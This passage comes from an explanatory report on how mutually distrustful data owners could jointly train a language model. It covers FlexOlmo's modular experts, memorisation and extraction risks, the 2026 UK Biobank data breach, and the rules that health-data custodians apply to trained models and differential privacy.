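3. Each owner also produces a list of numbers, r, that describes its kind of text. The list starts as the average of numerical summaries of sample documents, and training then adjusts it.
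4. Ai2 puts the experts and their lists into one model, without needing anyone's documents.

The owners never see each other's experts, but the experts remain compatible because each is trained to work with the same frozen public expert. In a small test, a model with this coordination scored 46.7, while an otherwise similar model without it scored 38.8.

When the finished model processes a word, represented by a list of numbers x, the router gives expert i the score r_i·x + b_i. The first term is larger when the word resembles that owner's text. The second, b_i, is a small penalty that stops an expert from claiming words the public expert could handle. The router picks the experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs:

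y = Σ p_i·M_i(x)

M_i(x) is the output of expert i, and p_i is its share of the result, which rises with its score.

Ai2 tested the method with seven data sets, including news, mathematics, computer code and Reddit posts. It held all seven itself and treated them as if they had different owners. The public model had 7 billion weights and the combined model 37 billion. *FlexOlmo* reports these average scores out of 100 on standard tests:

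| Model | Public text and three other sets | Public text and seven other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Public text only | 36.9 | 42.4 |
| Best single expert | 42.5 | 41.8 |
| Best earlier way of combining models | 43.4 | 47.6 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 52.4 |
| All data together, same computing | 46.3 | – |
| All data together, about twice the computing | 51.5 | – |

Ai2's headline claim is a 41 per cent improvement over the public model, but the averages for the full version give about 24 per cent. Much of the gain came from subjects in which the public model was weak. The mathematics score rose from 8.2 to 48.5, while the average on nine multiple-choice tests rose only from 68.7 to 70.8.

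The comparison with ordinary training is more useful for a group deciding whether to pool. A single model with all the data and enough computing to use them fully scored 3.7 points more than FlexOlmo. With the same computing as FlexOlmo, it could use only half the data and scored slightly less than FlexOlmo. The loss from keeping data apart was therefore modest in this test. It might be larger for A and C, because the seven sets in the test differed by subject. Mathematics and news are easy for a router to separate, but two neighbours' newspapers in related languages may be harder.

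### Taking an expert out again

An owner that wants to leave can have its expert and its list deleted, with no retraining. The other experts were never trained on its documents, so the deletion removes what the model learned from them. When Ai2 removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks.

This is the closest thing in the technical literature to a right to withdraw, but it has limits. Ai2 offers an optional step that adjusts the router using public documents similar to each owner's private ones. This step raised the full model's average from 51.3 to 52.4, but if an owner leaves, the lists of documents chosen for the other owners still contain a faint trace of that owner. More importantly, C can remove its expert only from copies that someone agrees to change. If A has already downloaded the whole model, A can keep using C's expert.

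A could also study that expert for clues about C's data. To measure this risk, Ai2 took 10,000 documents from the mathematics set, gave each model the opening of each document and generated ten continuations. It counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 per cent similar to the original. The public model, which was not trained on the set, had an extraction rate of 0.1 per cent because some passages are easy to guess. The rate was 0.7 per cent for the combined model and 1.6 per cent, or about 160 documents, for a separate model trained on the mathematics data.

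Those figures should not reassure C much. Extracting 160 documents from a set of mathematics pages may not matter, but extracting one interview could endanger a family. C's archive is also much smaller. If it has 5,000 interviews of 10,000 words each, training on them alone for as long as Ai2 trained each expert (50 billion words and parts of words) would mean going over them several hundred times. When Ai2 deliberately overtrained a model with 100 passes over a small data set, it could extract 60 per cent of the documents. C would have to train for far less time, mix in other text, or use differential privacy, which Ai2 recommends for sensitive data.

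The router also reveals something about the data. *MetaMoE* (2026) argues that FlexOlmo's lists expose the average of an owner's documents, and proposes diluting it with public text. FlexOlmo keeps adjusting the lists during training, so an outsider may not recover the exact average, but could still learn the subject of a small archive. Even users who never see the weights may learn something about the data, since *Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) finds that attackers can work out which experts a model uses and treat the pattern as a fingerprint of its training data.

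### What has followed FlexOlmo

A FlexOlmo model grows by billions of weights with each new data owner. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of the full-sized experts with compact approximations. The resulting model scored 47.18 with 10.75 billion weights, compared with 45.46 for a FlexOlmo model with 33.27 billion. Tasks that depend on reasoning needed larger experts than those that depend on knowledge.

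That work is part of Danish Foundation Models, a project to build open models for Danish. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) reports that Danish hospitals, universities and public bodies have text the project could use but they cannot share, so there is a real need for the method. But Pirchert and colleagues made their small experts by compressing ones Ai2 had already trained, so the experts' scores do not show how the method performs on private Danish records.

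FlexOlmo deals with pretraining, but A, B and C also need a model that answers questions well, which takes further training. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to this later stage with a method called BAR. They trained separate experts in mathematics, code, software tool use and safety, then combined them into a model that scored 49.1. A model retrained on all the data scored 50.5, or 47.8 without an intermediate training stage on large specialist collections.

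BAR gives up some of the separation that makes FlexOlmo attractive. Morrison and colleagues found that experts learned poorly if all the shared parts stayed frozen, so they let each expert's copy of those parts change and then averaged the copies. If C left, the others would have to redo the average without C's copy. BAR also trains the router on examples from every expert's data. This step needs only 5 per cent of the question-and-answer data, but C would have to give that sample to whoever did the training, and should leave the interviews out of it. *DistMoE* (2026), which deals with models that also handle images, tries to avoid this problem by preparing each router entry before the experts are combined.

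### Who pays, and who writes the code?

If owners keep their data at home, much of the computing has to happen there too. Ai2 used 512 high-end chips for three days to train the public model. Each owner trains on a twentieth as much text, which would take about ten days on eight such chips, and longer in practice because two experts run side by side. A could probably afford that. C might have to rent computers abroad, and would then need to trust whoever owns them with the interviews. The combined model also takes more computing to run. A version of FlexOlmo with three active experts needed 2.5 times as much computing per answer as an ordinary model of the same base size.

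Federated learning also requires contributors to coordinate their training. With the usual method, a round ends only when the slowest contributor has finished, so C's old machines could hold up A's new ones, and A could stall the project by going offline. With FlexOlmo, data owners can train whenever they like.

Unequal contributions remain a problem whether or not the data are pooled. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) compared federated training with separate training for 25 medical centres of very different sizes. Average performance rose from 0.845 to 0.872 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 24 centres improved, but centres whose own models were weakest tended to gain most. Kuo and colleagues' interviewees described the same pattern, and said that groups usually dealt with it by admitting only members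 of similar size and asking for roughly equal contributions. A, B and C could not meet those conditions. One interviewee suggested that two small competitors might have good reason to cooperate against a larger one, which would suit B and C better than A.

In all four arrangements, someone's program directly handles the data. A has the most money and perhaps the most engineers, so it might well offer to write that program. C would then be running its opponent's code on its interviews. A hostile programmer could hide passages in the weights in a form that an ordinary extraction test would miss. Honest mistakes are also hard to spot. Garcia-Dias and colleagues describe an error that fed a model sideways X-rays, which lowered every score without producing a warning.

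If every site reviews all the code itself, the work is slow and the quality uneven. A single central reviewer would be another party that everyone has to trust. Kotevska and colleagues favour a system in which several reviewers sign each version of a program and each site decides whose signatures it accepts. C could run only programs signed by a reviewer it had chosen. It would still have to find and pay a competent reviewer, and have the review repeated whenever the program changed.

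## What happens when someone breaks the terms?

Reviewed programs and guarded computers make a breach less likely, but a pool with many users is still likely to have one eventually. UK Biobank, a charity that holds health records, physical measurements and genetic data from 500,000 British volunteers, had a serious breach in April 2026, when sellers offered participants' records on a Chinese website. The charity set up an Oversight Committee to investigate (UK Biobank, 2026). The committee's June report describes in detail how the records got out and what the organisation could not establish afterwards. A, B and C would probably find a breach harder to handle because, unlike UK Biobank's volunteers, they distrust each other.

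### From downloads to a platform

When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, approved institutions downloaded de-identified data to their own computers. Each institution signed a material transfer agreement, a three-year contract that allowed it to use the data only for an approved project, prohibited it from passing the data on and required it to delete the data at the end. UK Biobank monitored compliance largely through annual reports that the institutions wrote themselves.

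Whole genome sequences were too large to download, so UK Biobank built an online platform for analysing them and opened it to all approved users in 2021. Researchers could still download most other data until mid-2024, when UK Biobank made the platform the normal way to access all its data and blocked downloads of its own files.

The block didn't cover files that researchers had made themselves, because they need to download tables and charts for publication. Nobody checked what was in those files, so a user could copy participants' records into a new file, alter it slightly and download it as if it were a research result. The rules forbade this and every user had training, but the platform did not prevent it.

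UK Biobank knew it needed output checks. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government not to offer family doctors' records on the platform until it had them. It estimated that manual checking would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it decided to develop an automated system and began the tender in February 2026. Meanwhile, the records already on the platform had no such protection. UK Biobank has more than 28,000 researchers on its mailing list. A, B and C would have far fewer, so they could probably afford a human checker from the first day.

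### Three listings among more than 160

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank about a listing on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for private sellers. Staff investigated more than 160 listings there from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download. Three appeared to offer participants' records.

UK Biobank was already paying a company to search the internet and the dark web for its data, but the searches missed the listings. The independent risk expert who advised the committee thought UK Biobank might never have found out without the email. On 25 April a second anonymous researcher, also presumably in China, reported a training company called MUMDATA. By June UK Biobank had not established how involved the company was.

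Getting a sample of the data from a seller was harder than tracing it. UK Biobank gives each project a different set of code numbers for the participants, so even a screenshot can show which project's data a seller has. Staff posed as a buyer to get screenshots from the first seller, and a contractor obtained an extract from the third.

| Listing | What it offered | Where the trail led | Explanation so far |
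|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records of all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes | Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate outside the project used a colleague's account |
| 2 | Computer code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of records | Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital (screenshot); Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital (data set) | None |
| 3 | Records including some health outcomes | Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee outside the project used a registered researcher's account |

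Two governments helped remove the listings. By 17 April UK Biobank had written to three Chinese institutions and Alibaba, and it hired a Chinese law firm to send takedown notices. On 20 April it asked the British government for help. The Chinese government also supported the request, and the listings UK Biobank had reported seemed to be gone by the next morning. Alibaba then set up automatic searches to catch new ones.

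A and C could not count on that kind of help. If one of A's citizens offered C's interviews for sale, A's government might see no reason to act quickly. The founding agreement could require each government to act against such listings within a fixed time.

### What UK Biobank could prove

The code numbers identify a project, but a project may involve several institutions and many people. UK Biobank relied on the lead investigators to tell it who was responsible, and it could not independently verify what they said. Two hospitals blamed someone outside the approved project. That may be true, but it also shifts blame away from the hospitals, and the report does not establish whether the account holders lent their log-ins or lost control of them. UK Biobank has begun examining the platform's activity logs, which go back only to mid-2024 and may be incomplete.

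The screenshot in the second listing showed code numbers from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The hospital's investigator contacted the seller, reviewed the data set on offer and replied that the hospital had never received it. UK Biobank then analysed a copy and traced it to a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody has explained why the screenshot showed Beijing Chao-Yang's code numbers. UK Biobank still banned Beijing Chao-Yang and its partner, the China-Japan Union Hospital, though it may reconsider when the investigation ends. The report mentions letters to the Shanghai hospital and its partners but no ban.

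A, B and C should separate temporary suspension from expulsion in their agreement. A suspension needs much weaker evidence, because it makes sense to cut off access quickly while data may still be leaking. If the same evidence were enough for expulsion, one member could try to get another expelled by planting a screenshot.

The committee believes nobody bought the data and reports no evidence of a sale. However, UK Biobank's contractor obtained an extract, so at least one seller could supply the data.

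### Copies beyond anyone's control

Only a few people seem to have been behind the listings. Far more copies had left UK Biobank legitimately earlier. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before the 2024 change, and about 700 had not confirmed deleting their copies after their contracts ended. Some of those 700 may have deleted the data and ignored the reminders, but UK Biobank can't tell which. Another 200 or so had exemptions from the download block. UK Biobank introduced the exemptions after imaging researchers objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed.

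Some copies have reached the public internet by accident. Journals often require researchers to publish their code, and some researchers have uploaded participants' data with it to sites such as GitHub. The committee describes the problem but doesn't count the cases. medConfidential, a British group that campaigns on medical privacy, puts the number at more than 500 in *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* and says UK Biobank has admitted they happened.

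UK Biobank's contract lets it audit deletion, and the platform gives it some leverage. In *UKB-RAP*, a notice to researchers, its chief executive, Collins (2026), says that only institutions that have completed their training and annual reports and deleted the data from finished projects will regain access. He also warns of sanctions for anyone who posts participants' data with their code. These conditions should work on a university that still needs the platform, but an institution that finished its research in 2019 has little to lose by ignoring them. A, B and C could take a deposit before releasing any data and return it only once an auditor confirms deletion.

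### Closing the platform to everyone

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April at the government's request, shortly before a minister told Parliament about the listings. The minister's statement, *2026 Statement on UK Biobank Data* (Murray, 2026), describes UK Biobank as a charity independent of government. That is its legal status, but it relies on public funders and NHS records, so it could hardly have refused the request.

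The closure ended running analyses and locked out researchers who had done nothing wrong. They wrote to UK Biobank about missed thesis deadlines, conference submissions and funded projects that were falling behind. Most of those who wrote understood the need for the suspension but were losing patience, partly because they had no clear timetable for getting back in. UK Biobank had first told them to expect access again in early May, which proved unrealistic.

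UK Biobank's own staff had already made a more general case for open access in *The advantages of UK Biobank's open access strategy for health research* (Conroy, Sellors et al., 2019). The volunteers had agreed to let researchers use their data on equal terms, whether British or foreign, academic or commercial. While the platform is closed, their data can do little of the good they were promised.

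The case for closure is that anyone with an account could have repeated the export the next day, and nobody can reliably recover the copies. That is a convincing reason to stop downloads at once, but a weaker one to stop all analysis for months. The reopening plan partly reflects this, since it lets researchers work on the platform before they can take results away. The plan then adds a manual output check with limited capacity, followed by an automated one in early 2027.

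According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, the date depends on better software, outside experts' assurance that the platform is secure, and approval from the government bodies that supply health records. medConfidential argues that NHS England and Genomics England, which run their own research environments, could have taken in the data and the users quickly. That may be optimistic for such a large resource, but a smaller pool could arrange a standby custodian in advance. A, B and C would all have to accept the custodian.

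UK Biobank planned to start reopening in September, but researchers were still locked out in mid-September. According to the Chinese news outlet Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins wrote on 22 October that an independent security company had confirmed the platform met its requirements. He was waiting for approval from the government and the national bodies that control health data. University of Manchester Research IT's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) advertises a session on 16 December about the "staged reopening", but does not say whether anyone can log in yet.

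### Why so few participants left

UK Biobank wrote to about 425,000 participants, everyone it could still contact. By 22 May, 276 had asked to withdraw. Of these, 158 had confirmed, 9 had changed their minds and 109 were undecided or had not replied. The confirmed withdrawals amount to about one in 2,700 of the participants contacted.

So the breach did not cause a mass exit, and UK Biobank can carry on as a study. But the figures are much weaker evidence that participants were content. Some may not have read the message, and the count stopped about two weeks after the last letters went out. Others may have been angry but unwilling to damage research they believed in. Leaving also does little to protect participants from a leak that has already happened.

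Earlier press reports about approved researchers in China had led to 166 confirmed withdrawals, slightly more than the attempted sale had caused by late May. Participants may therefore care at least as much about who uses their data with permission as about theft, although withdrawals after the attempted sale could still rise. Far more customers left 23andMe, where about one in eight deleted their accounts after the bankruptcy filing. But they were facing a new owner, and they had paid for a service rather than volunteered for a study.

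The committee found that the timing upset people most. Many heard the news from the media first, because UK Biobank had agreed not to announce anything before the minister spoke. It finished sending emails on 1 May and letters on 7 May. Participants who had heard the news elsewhere experienced what the report calls a "trust shock", and their tone improved once UK Biobank had contacted them directly.

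C's departure would remove a fifth of the documents and all the interviews, whereas one person leaving a study of 500,000 makes almost no difference. C therefore has bargaining power that no individual volunteer has. C's families lack that power, and if few of them complained, that would be poor evidence that they accepted what had happened.

### An inquiry from the inside

The committee made nine recommendations, and UK Biobank's board accepted all of them. Under two of them, staff should report an incident to a standing committee of the board within 24 hours (in April, the full board heard after a week), and UK Biobank should be able to write to every participant on the same day. Four call for reviews of its computer security, its access procedures, its appetite for risk and the chance that someone could identify participants, including through AI models trained on their data. The other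 three call for a security team to look for leaks, the removal of downloaded copies (with audits) and an output check.

medConfidential calls the report neither comprehensive nor forensic. Its main complaint is that the terms of reference covered only the Chinese listings and left out more than 500 other exposures. The report also omits Yale University, although the minister had named Yale in Parliament as having broken the rules. The committee interviewed seven executives and two participants in one day, and no other staff. UK Biobank's General Counsel served as its secretary.

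These objections have some merit. All five committee members already sat on other UK Biobank committees, and one of them chaired the committee that approves access. The General Counsel, Jonathan Sellors, was also one of the executives interviewed and a co-author of the 2019 defence of open access. Even so, the report contains plenty that embarrasses UK Biobank, including the missing output check and the 700 unconfirmed deletions, so its narrow scope is a bigger weakness than any sign of a cover-up.

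medConfidential also spotted a loose use of words. UK Biobank follows the Five Safes, a British framework that asks whether the data, projects, people, settings and outputs are safe. The original definition of safe outputs requires someone to screen results before release. UK Biobank met this test, by its own account, because it reviewed researchers' publications, but by then the files have already left. Two contributors could sign an agreement that promised "safe outputs" and have quite different things in mind.

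If the custodian investigated a breach, whichever contributor lost would have good reason to reject the findings. A, B and C could instead name an outside investigator in their founding agreement, with the right to read the logs and question junior staff, who often know which rules everyone ignores.

### When the user has permission but the purpose is wrong

An approved user can also put data to a use that the people it came from would have refused. The best-known example is that of the Havasupai, a small Native American tribe in the Grand Canyon. From 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members who were worried about high rates of diabetes. The researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancestral migrations. The migration research was especially unwelcome because it contradicted the tribe's account of its origins in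 the canyon.

The tribe learned of these uses in 2003, when a member, Carletta Tilousi, attended a student's presentation at the university and asked whether the researchers had permission. The tribe then banned the university's staff from its reservation and sued. The geneticist who led the work maintained that the consent form covered these uses because it mentioned the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". In 2010 the university paid $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe and returned the remaining samples.

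Because the parties settled, no court decided what the consent form allowed. The Havasupai members thought they had agreed to research on diabetes, while the scientists relied on the form's broader wording. C could avoid that argument by listing the permitted uses and requiring fresh approval for any others. The samples were also easier to recover than data would be, because the university could return the tubes, though it could not make people forget the published results.

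In October 2024, UK Biobank faced a dispute over what its data was being used for. The Guardian reported that members of a group promoting "race science", the claim that races differ innately in traits such as intelligence, had told an undercover investigator that they had UK Biobank data. UK Biobank called the newspaper's claims unfounded in *A message to our participants* (2024).

The denial may well be right. Anyone can download summary statistics from UK Biobank studies, and four of the five data sets that its contractor obtained through Xianyu in 2026 were of this kind. The group could have boasted of having UK Biobank data without holding any participant's record. But UK Biobank could not easily rule out that the group did hold such records, because by then hundreds of institutions had copies outside its control, and the 2026 listings showed that its searches could miss records on open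 sale.

UK Biobank checks that approved users' publications match the project it approved and that the authors were registered on it. This can catch researchers who stray from their plan and publish the result. It does little against someone who works in secret, or against a hostile study that fits the approved purpose, such as the selective history of C's families that A's historian could write.

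### Punishing a country for a few people

A custodian takes a bigger risk when it gives access to people in a country where it cannot investigate or punish them, which could be a reason for UK Biobank to ban researchers in China. The sellers it has traced worked at Chinese hospitals. UK Biobank could not question them itself, and British authorities have little power to make them answer. The UK's data protection regulator has opened a criminal inquiry into whether someone outside UK Biobank obtained or disclosed personal data unlawfully, but it would need China's cooperation to do much about any offender it identifies.

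UK Biobank banned particular hospitals in China rather than the whole country. That looks like the better choice, partly because both tip-offs apparently came from researchers there. A national ban would have shut out the kind of people who exposed the problem, and it would not have retrieved the copies already in China. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that the main concern is data moving beyond approved control, not international collaboration as such, and recommends continued oversight after researchers get access.

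Other British holders of health data do restrict access by country. Our Future Health's *Countries and territories of access* excludes places under British, EU or American sanctions and any others the study considers too high a risk. Genomics England's *Privacy notice* also limits access by country, though individual records stay inside its research environment.

On 2 July 2026, the UK Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which covers how publicly funded holders of human genomic data should decide who gets access, which security requirements apply and what to consider when an application comes from abroad. The Health Research Authority, which coordinates research governance, welcomed the guidance as timely after the concerns about UK Biobank (*Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data*, 2026). It expects the guidance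 to work through secure research environments and controls on international access. The guidance leaves the holder to weigh each foreign application, whereas NIH's rule in the United States shuts out whole countries.

If a student in country A sold C's interviews and the three-country pool expelled A, the pool would lose half its documents, and B would suffer for an offence it had no part in. If nothing happened to A, C would have little reason to stay. Sanctions could instead start with the student and the student's university, and extend to A's other institutions only if A's government obstructed the investigation. Even then, any university in A that handed over its own records should keep its access, because C will need people in A who are willing to report the next breach.

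## Do a contributor's terms still bind after the model is trained?

Banning a data user cuts off their access to the pool, but any model they have already trained will still work. Whether C's terms apply to that model depends partly on their wording, since an agreement about "data" may or may not cover model weights. It also depends on whether anyone can extract C's documents from the weights or remove their influence.

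### How weights hold on to documents

Suppose one of C's interviews contains the words "they burned the mill at", followed by the name of a village. Any text in C's language helps a model predict the ordinary words in that sentence, but perhaps only this interview helps it predict the village. If training repeats the passage often enough, the model may memorise the name and supply it whenever someone types the words before it, and larger models generally memorise more.

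Models have ample capacity to store such details. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimate in *How much can language models memorize?* that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits of information per weight, so a model with seven billion weights could hold about 3 gigabytes. If C has 5,000 interviews of 10,000 words each, they would take up roughly a tenth of that as plain text. The other documents in the pool give the interviews some protection, because a model trained on far more text than it can store keeps less of each document and relies more on general patterns.

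Memorisation of health records is hard to measure, because a model may continue a patient's history correctly just by predicting what usually happens to similar patients. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate memorisation from this kind of prediction. They trained small models on the hospital records of 228,508 American patients and compared results for those patients with results for others whose records were not used in training.

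In one test, the model was given part of a patient's record to continue. It did better when given more of the record, but its advantage on patients from the training set never exceeded about 0.7 percentage points. In another, the researchers gave the model just enough of each depressed patient's record to make the excerpt unique, leaving out the diagnosis. At its best stage of training, the model produced the diagnosis in 16.4 per cent of attempts for patients in the training set and 16.8 per cent for patients outside it, so it had not usefully memorised who was depressed.

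The third test used canaries, which are random markers placed in data so that their appearance in a model shows the data were used. Stibbe and colleagues added a random A or B to the end of every patient's record. A model can't predict a random letter from medical knowledge, so one that guesses better than chance must have memorised something. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for the rest. When they deliberately overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients, it scored 1.000.

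The main result is reassuring for a large set of similar records, but the models had only 49.5 million weights, and the short prompts in the depression test may have missed some memorisation. For C's small archive, the overtrained model is the better guide, as it was in Ai2's tests of FlexOlmo. Medical language models may also memorise more than these figures suggest. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization in large language models in medicine*, found more memorisation than researchers had reported for general-purpose models.

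The danger also depends on who is questioning the model. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, judge a leak by what the model reveals and by how much the questioner must already know about the person. A stranger who extracts an interview without names may learn little, but an official in A with land registers and old police files could work out whose it is. The official might not even need the text. Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to test whether a given text or record was in its training data, and proof that a family gave an interview could be enough to endanger them.

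Existing law gives C limited help. Tonekaboni and colleagues explain that under European law a model's output can count as personal data even if it names no one, but the EU's AI Act doesn't limit how much a model may memorise. They find it unclear how US rules on de-identified health data apply when a model leaks training data. The contributors would have to write their own rule, as three large holders of health data have already tried to do.

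### Three rules for trained models

UK Biobank's rule, set out in *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, begins by dividing a model into its design and its weights. Researchers own both. They may license the design as they like, but they must return a copy of any weights they derived from participants' data, and UK Biobank can then offer those weights to other approved researchers. They may also share the trained model with outsiders, unless it can do one of the following:

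- retrieve all or part of a participant's actual record
- generate equivalent records, whether real or synthetic
- otherwise give its user something comparable to working with participants' records

The second condition is so broad that a model that produces realistic but invented patients would seem to fail it even if it had memorised no real patient's data. But UK Biobank lets the researcher decide whether a model meets the condition, and the researcher has usually spent months on the model and wants to publish it. If A's engineers could decide whether their model might reveal C's interviews, strict wording would give C little protection.

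NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies a generative model built from the agency's controlled-access genomic data, including the weights, as a "data derivative", so the rules for derivatives apply to it. Approved users may keep developing the model if NIH has approved that use, but they may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they must not keep it after the project closes. They can renew the project if they need more time.

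NIH called this a temporary pause. It explained in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) that models may memorise and leak their training data, and it asked for advice by July of that year. The research it listed was mainly about language models and privacy techniques in healthcare, so NIH was acting on a reasonable suspicion that genomic models could leak data, not on a known leak from one.

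The pause seems to have remained in effect after the consultation. NIH's draft policy of December 2025 sets no new rule for generative models, and NIH next published the responses to that draft, *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). The National Institute on Aging, part of NIH, lists the 2025 notice among the policies for its biobank.

The draft also discusses a different kind of tool, the imputation server, which fills gaps in a person's genetic data by comparing them with a large reference collection. People who use the server upload their data and receive results, but never get the collection. NIH is considering whether approved users may run such servers if the server is secure, resists known attacks and has a federal agency to fund or operate it. A pool that kept its model inside a secure research environment could adopt the first two conditions.

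The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) is closer to a pool than the other two, because it brings together data from many separate British studies that follow people over time. It doesn't let anyone take a model out of its secure research environment, whatever the model is for, because participants' data might be embedded in the weights (UK LLC, 2025). At that time researchers could still ask to bring a model in. UK LLC has since stopped that too, although it expects to relax the rule on imports as people understand the risks better (UK LLC, 2026).

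Researchers could also break a contributor's terms by using a model outside the approved project, even if the model memorised none of its training data. UK LLC approves projects to answer particular research questions, but a general model of health records can predict a vast range of outcomes. UK LLC's 2025 policy therefore required researchers to keep the training and use of a model within the approved project.

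| | UK Biobank | NIH genomic data | UK LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule treat a model as data? | Only if it can reveal or imitate participants' records | Yes, if it is generative | It assumes the weights may contain data |
| Can outsiders have the model? | Yes, if it passes the test | No, only collaborators who are approved users | No |
| Can the researcher keep it afterwards? | Yes | No, unless NIH renews the project | Not outside the environment |
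| Who decides whether it is safe? | The researcher | NIH | UK LLC |

C should copy NIH's definition, because it establishes in one line that terms on the data also cover the weights. The definition should extend to later models trained on the first model's answers; otherwise A could pass on C's material indirectly. But NIH's deletion requirement would defeat the purpose of this pool, since the contributors want a model that schools and offices can use for years. They could release a model trained on newspapers and court judgments, and keep any model trained on the interviews inside the secure research environment.

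### Foresight: a model that outran its purpose

The English project Foresight shows what can happen when a custodian and the people who supplied the data understand its purpose differently. Researchers at University College London and King's College London built a model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a language model predicts the next word. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, they trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people, covering more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. The data and the model stayed in NHS England's secure research environment.

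Some of the data came from general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who are legally responsible for their patients' records. NHS England began collecting these records in 2020 for COVID-19 purposes only. After the project publicised its AI model in May 2025, GPs' representatives learned that it had been trained on the records. The chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners said doctors wanted to be sure nobody was using data beyond its scope (RCGP, 2025). The college's joint committee with the British Medical Association asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the data protection regulator. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported that NHS England agreed to a pause while its data protection officer reviewed the project.

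The two sides disagreed about whether this was COVID research. Foresight's researchers maintained that it was, and NHS England's page describes the aim as predicting health outcomes after the pandemic but also lists uses beyond COVID among the team's future plans. The approval process was also disputed. NHS England describes "rigorous approval processes", while medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) alleges that Health Data Research UK, the charity that arranged access, approved the project itself without the usual review by GPs' representatives. When NHS England sent the charity's other pending projects to independent advisers that June, the advisers supported fewer than half.

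The campaigners also dispute that the records were anonymous. medConfidential points out that the dates a woman gave birth to her three children are almost certainly unique to her. Anyone who knows those dates could find her record and read the rest of it.

Foresight is still paused, according to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, which quotes the researchers' account from August 2026. They had trained several versions, including one on the full data set, and tested predictions about COVID, but had not asked to export any results when their access stopped. medConfidential says the regulator accepted the assurance that Foresight was a COVID project. medConfidential is hostile to the project, and the researchers could fairly reply that a paused project has little chance to demonstrate its benefits.

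In February 2026 the government widened the permitted uses of the GP data. NHS England must now share the data for other health research if certain conditions are met, according to its *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*. NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research service* limits this new purpose to consented research by approved studies. The new rule does not seem to cover Foresight, because its 57 million patients had not individually agreed to take part.

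The pause was effective because the model was kept in one environment, where NHS England could cut off the data and the weights together. The data's suppliers say they never agreed to the training, and NHS England still has to decide what should eventually happen to the model. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (medConfidential, 2026) argues that only findings should leave such an environment, because people can check a finding in a way they cannot check several gigabytes of weights. That rule would suit medical research, but training a language model for schools produces no separate finding to export.

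A list of permitted uses might have helped the Havasupai, but it leaves room for this kind of dispute unless it also specifies who interprets it. If the list includes "language technology", A may sincerely believe that this covers a system that screens asylum claims by dialect. C should have the final say on what the list means for its own data, and should be told about any new kind of model before the press is.

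### What differential privacy promises

A contributor would rather have a model that could not betray its records in the first place. Differential privacy offers this in a limited, mathematical sense. It sets a limit on how much one record can change what a computation reveals. Let D be the whole pool and D′ the same pool without one record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of models it might produce,

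Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Training has to involve chance for this to work, which is the purpose of the noise that contributors can add in federated learning. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller is stronger. δ (delta) allows for a very small probability of failure, which can be ignored in the examples below.

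Suppose an official in A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a certain family gave C an interview. To update those odds, the official multiplies them by how much likelier the finished model is if the interview was in the pool than if it was not. Differential privacy caps that factor at e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. The odds can therefore rise to at most 2.7 to 4, a probability of about 40 per cent, however cleverly the official questions the model and whatever else the official knows. That limit may not reassure the family, and at an ε of 8 the cap is nearly 3,000.

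The guarantee weakens quickly for groups of records. For k records, the factor becomes e^(kε), so when ε is 1, the limit for a family with five interviews is about 148. If C supplied 200,000 of the pool's million documents, the limit for those documents together is e^200,000, which has more than 86,000 digits, so in practice it limits nothing.

If 60,000 of C's documents mention a particular epidemic and the custodian publishes the total with enough noise for an ε of 1, the noise typically changes the answer by about one. Readers learn that about 60,000 documents mention the disease, but they can't tell whether any single clinic record does. A model trained with the same protection could likewise learn what C's people have in common, including what they believe about the border.

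In principle, C could ask for a guarantee that treats its entire archive as one record. Training would then produce nearly the same range of models, with nearly the same probabilities, whether or not C joined, so the model could hardly learn C's language from C's documents. This would protect C very well, but it would also remove C's reason for joining the pool.

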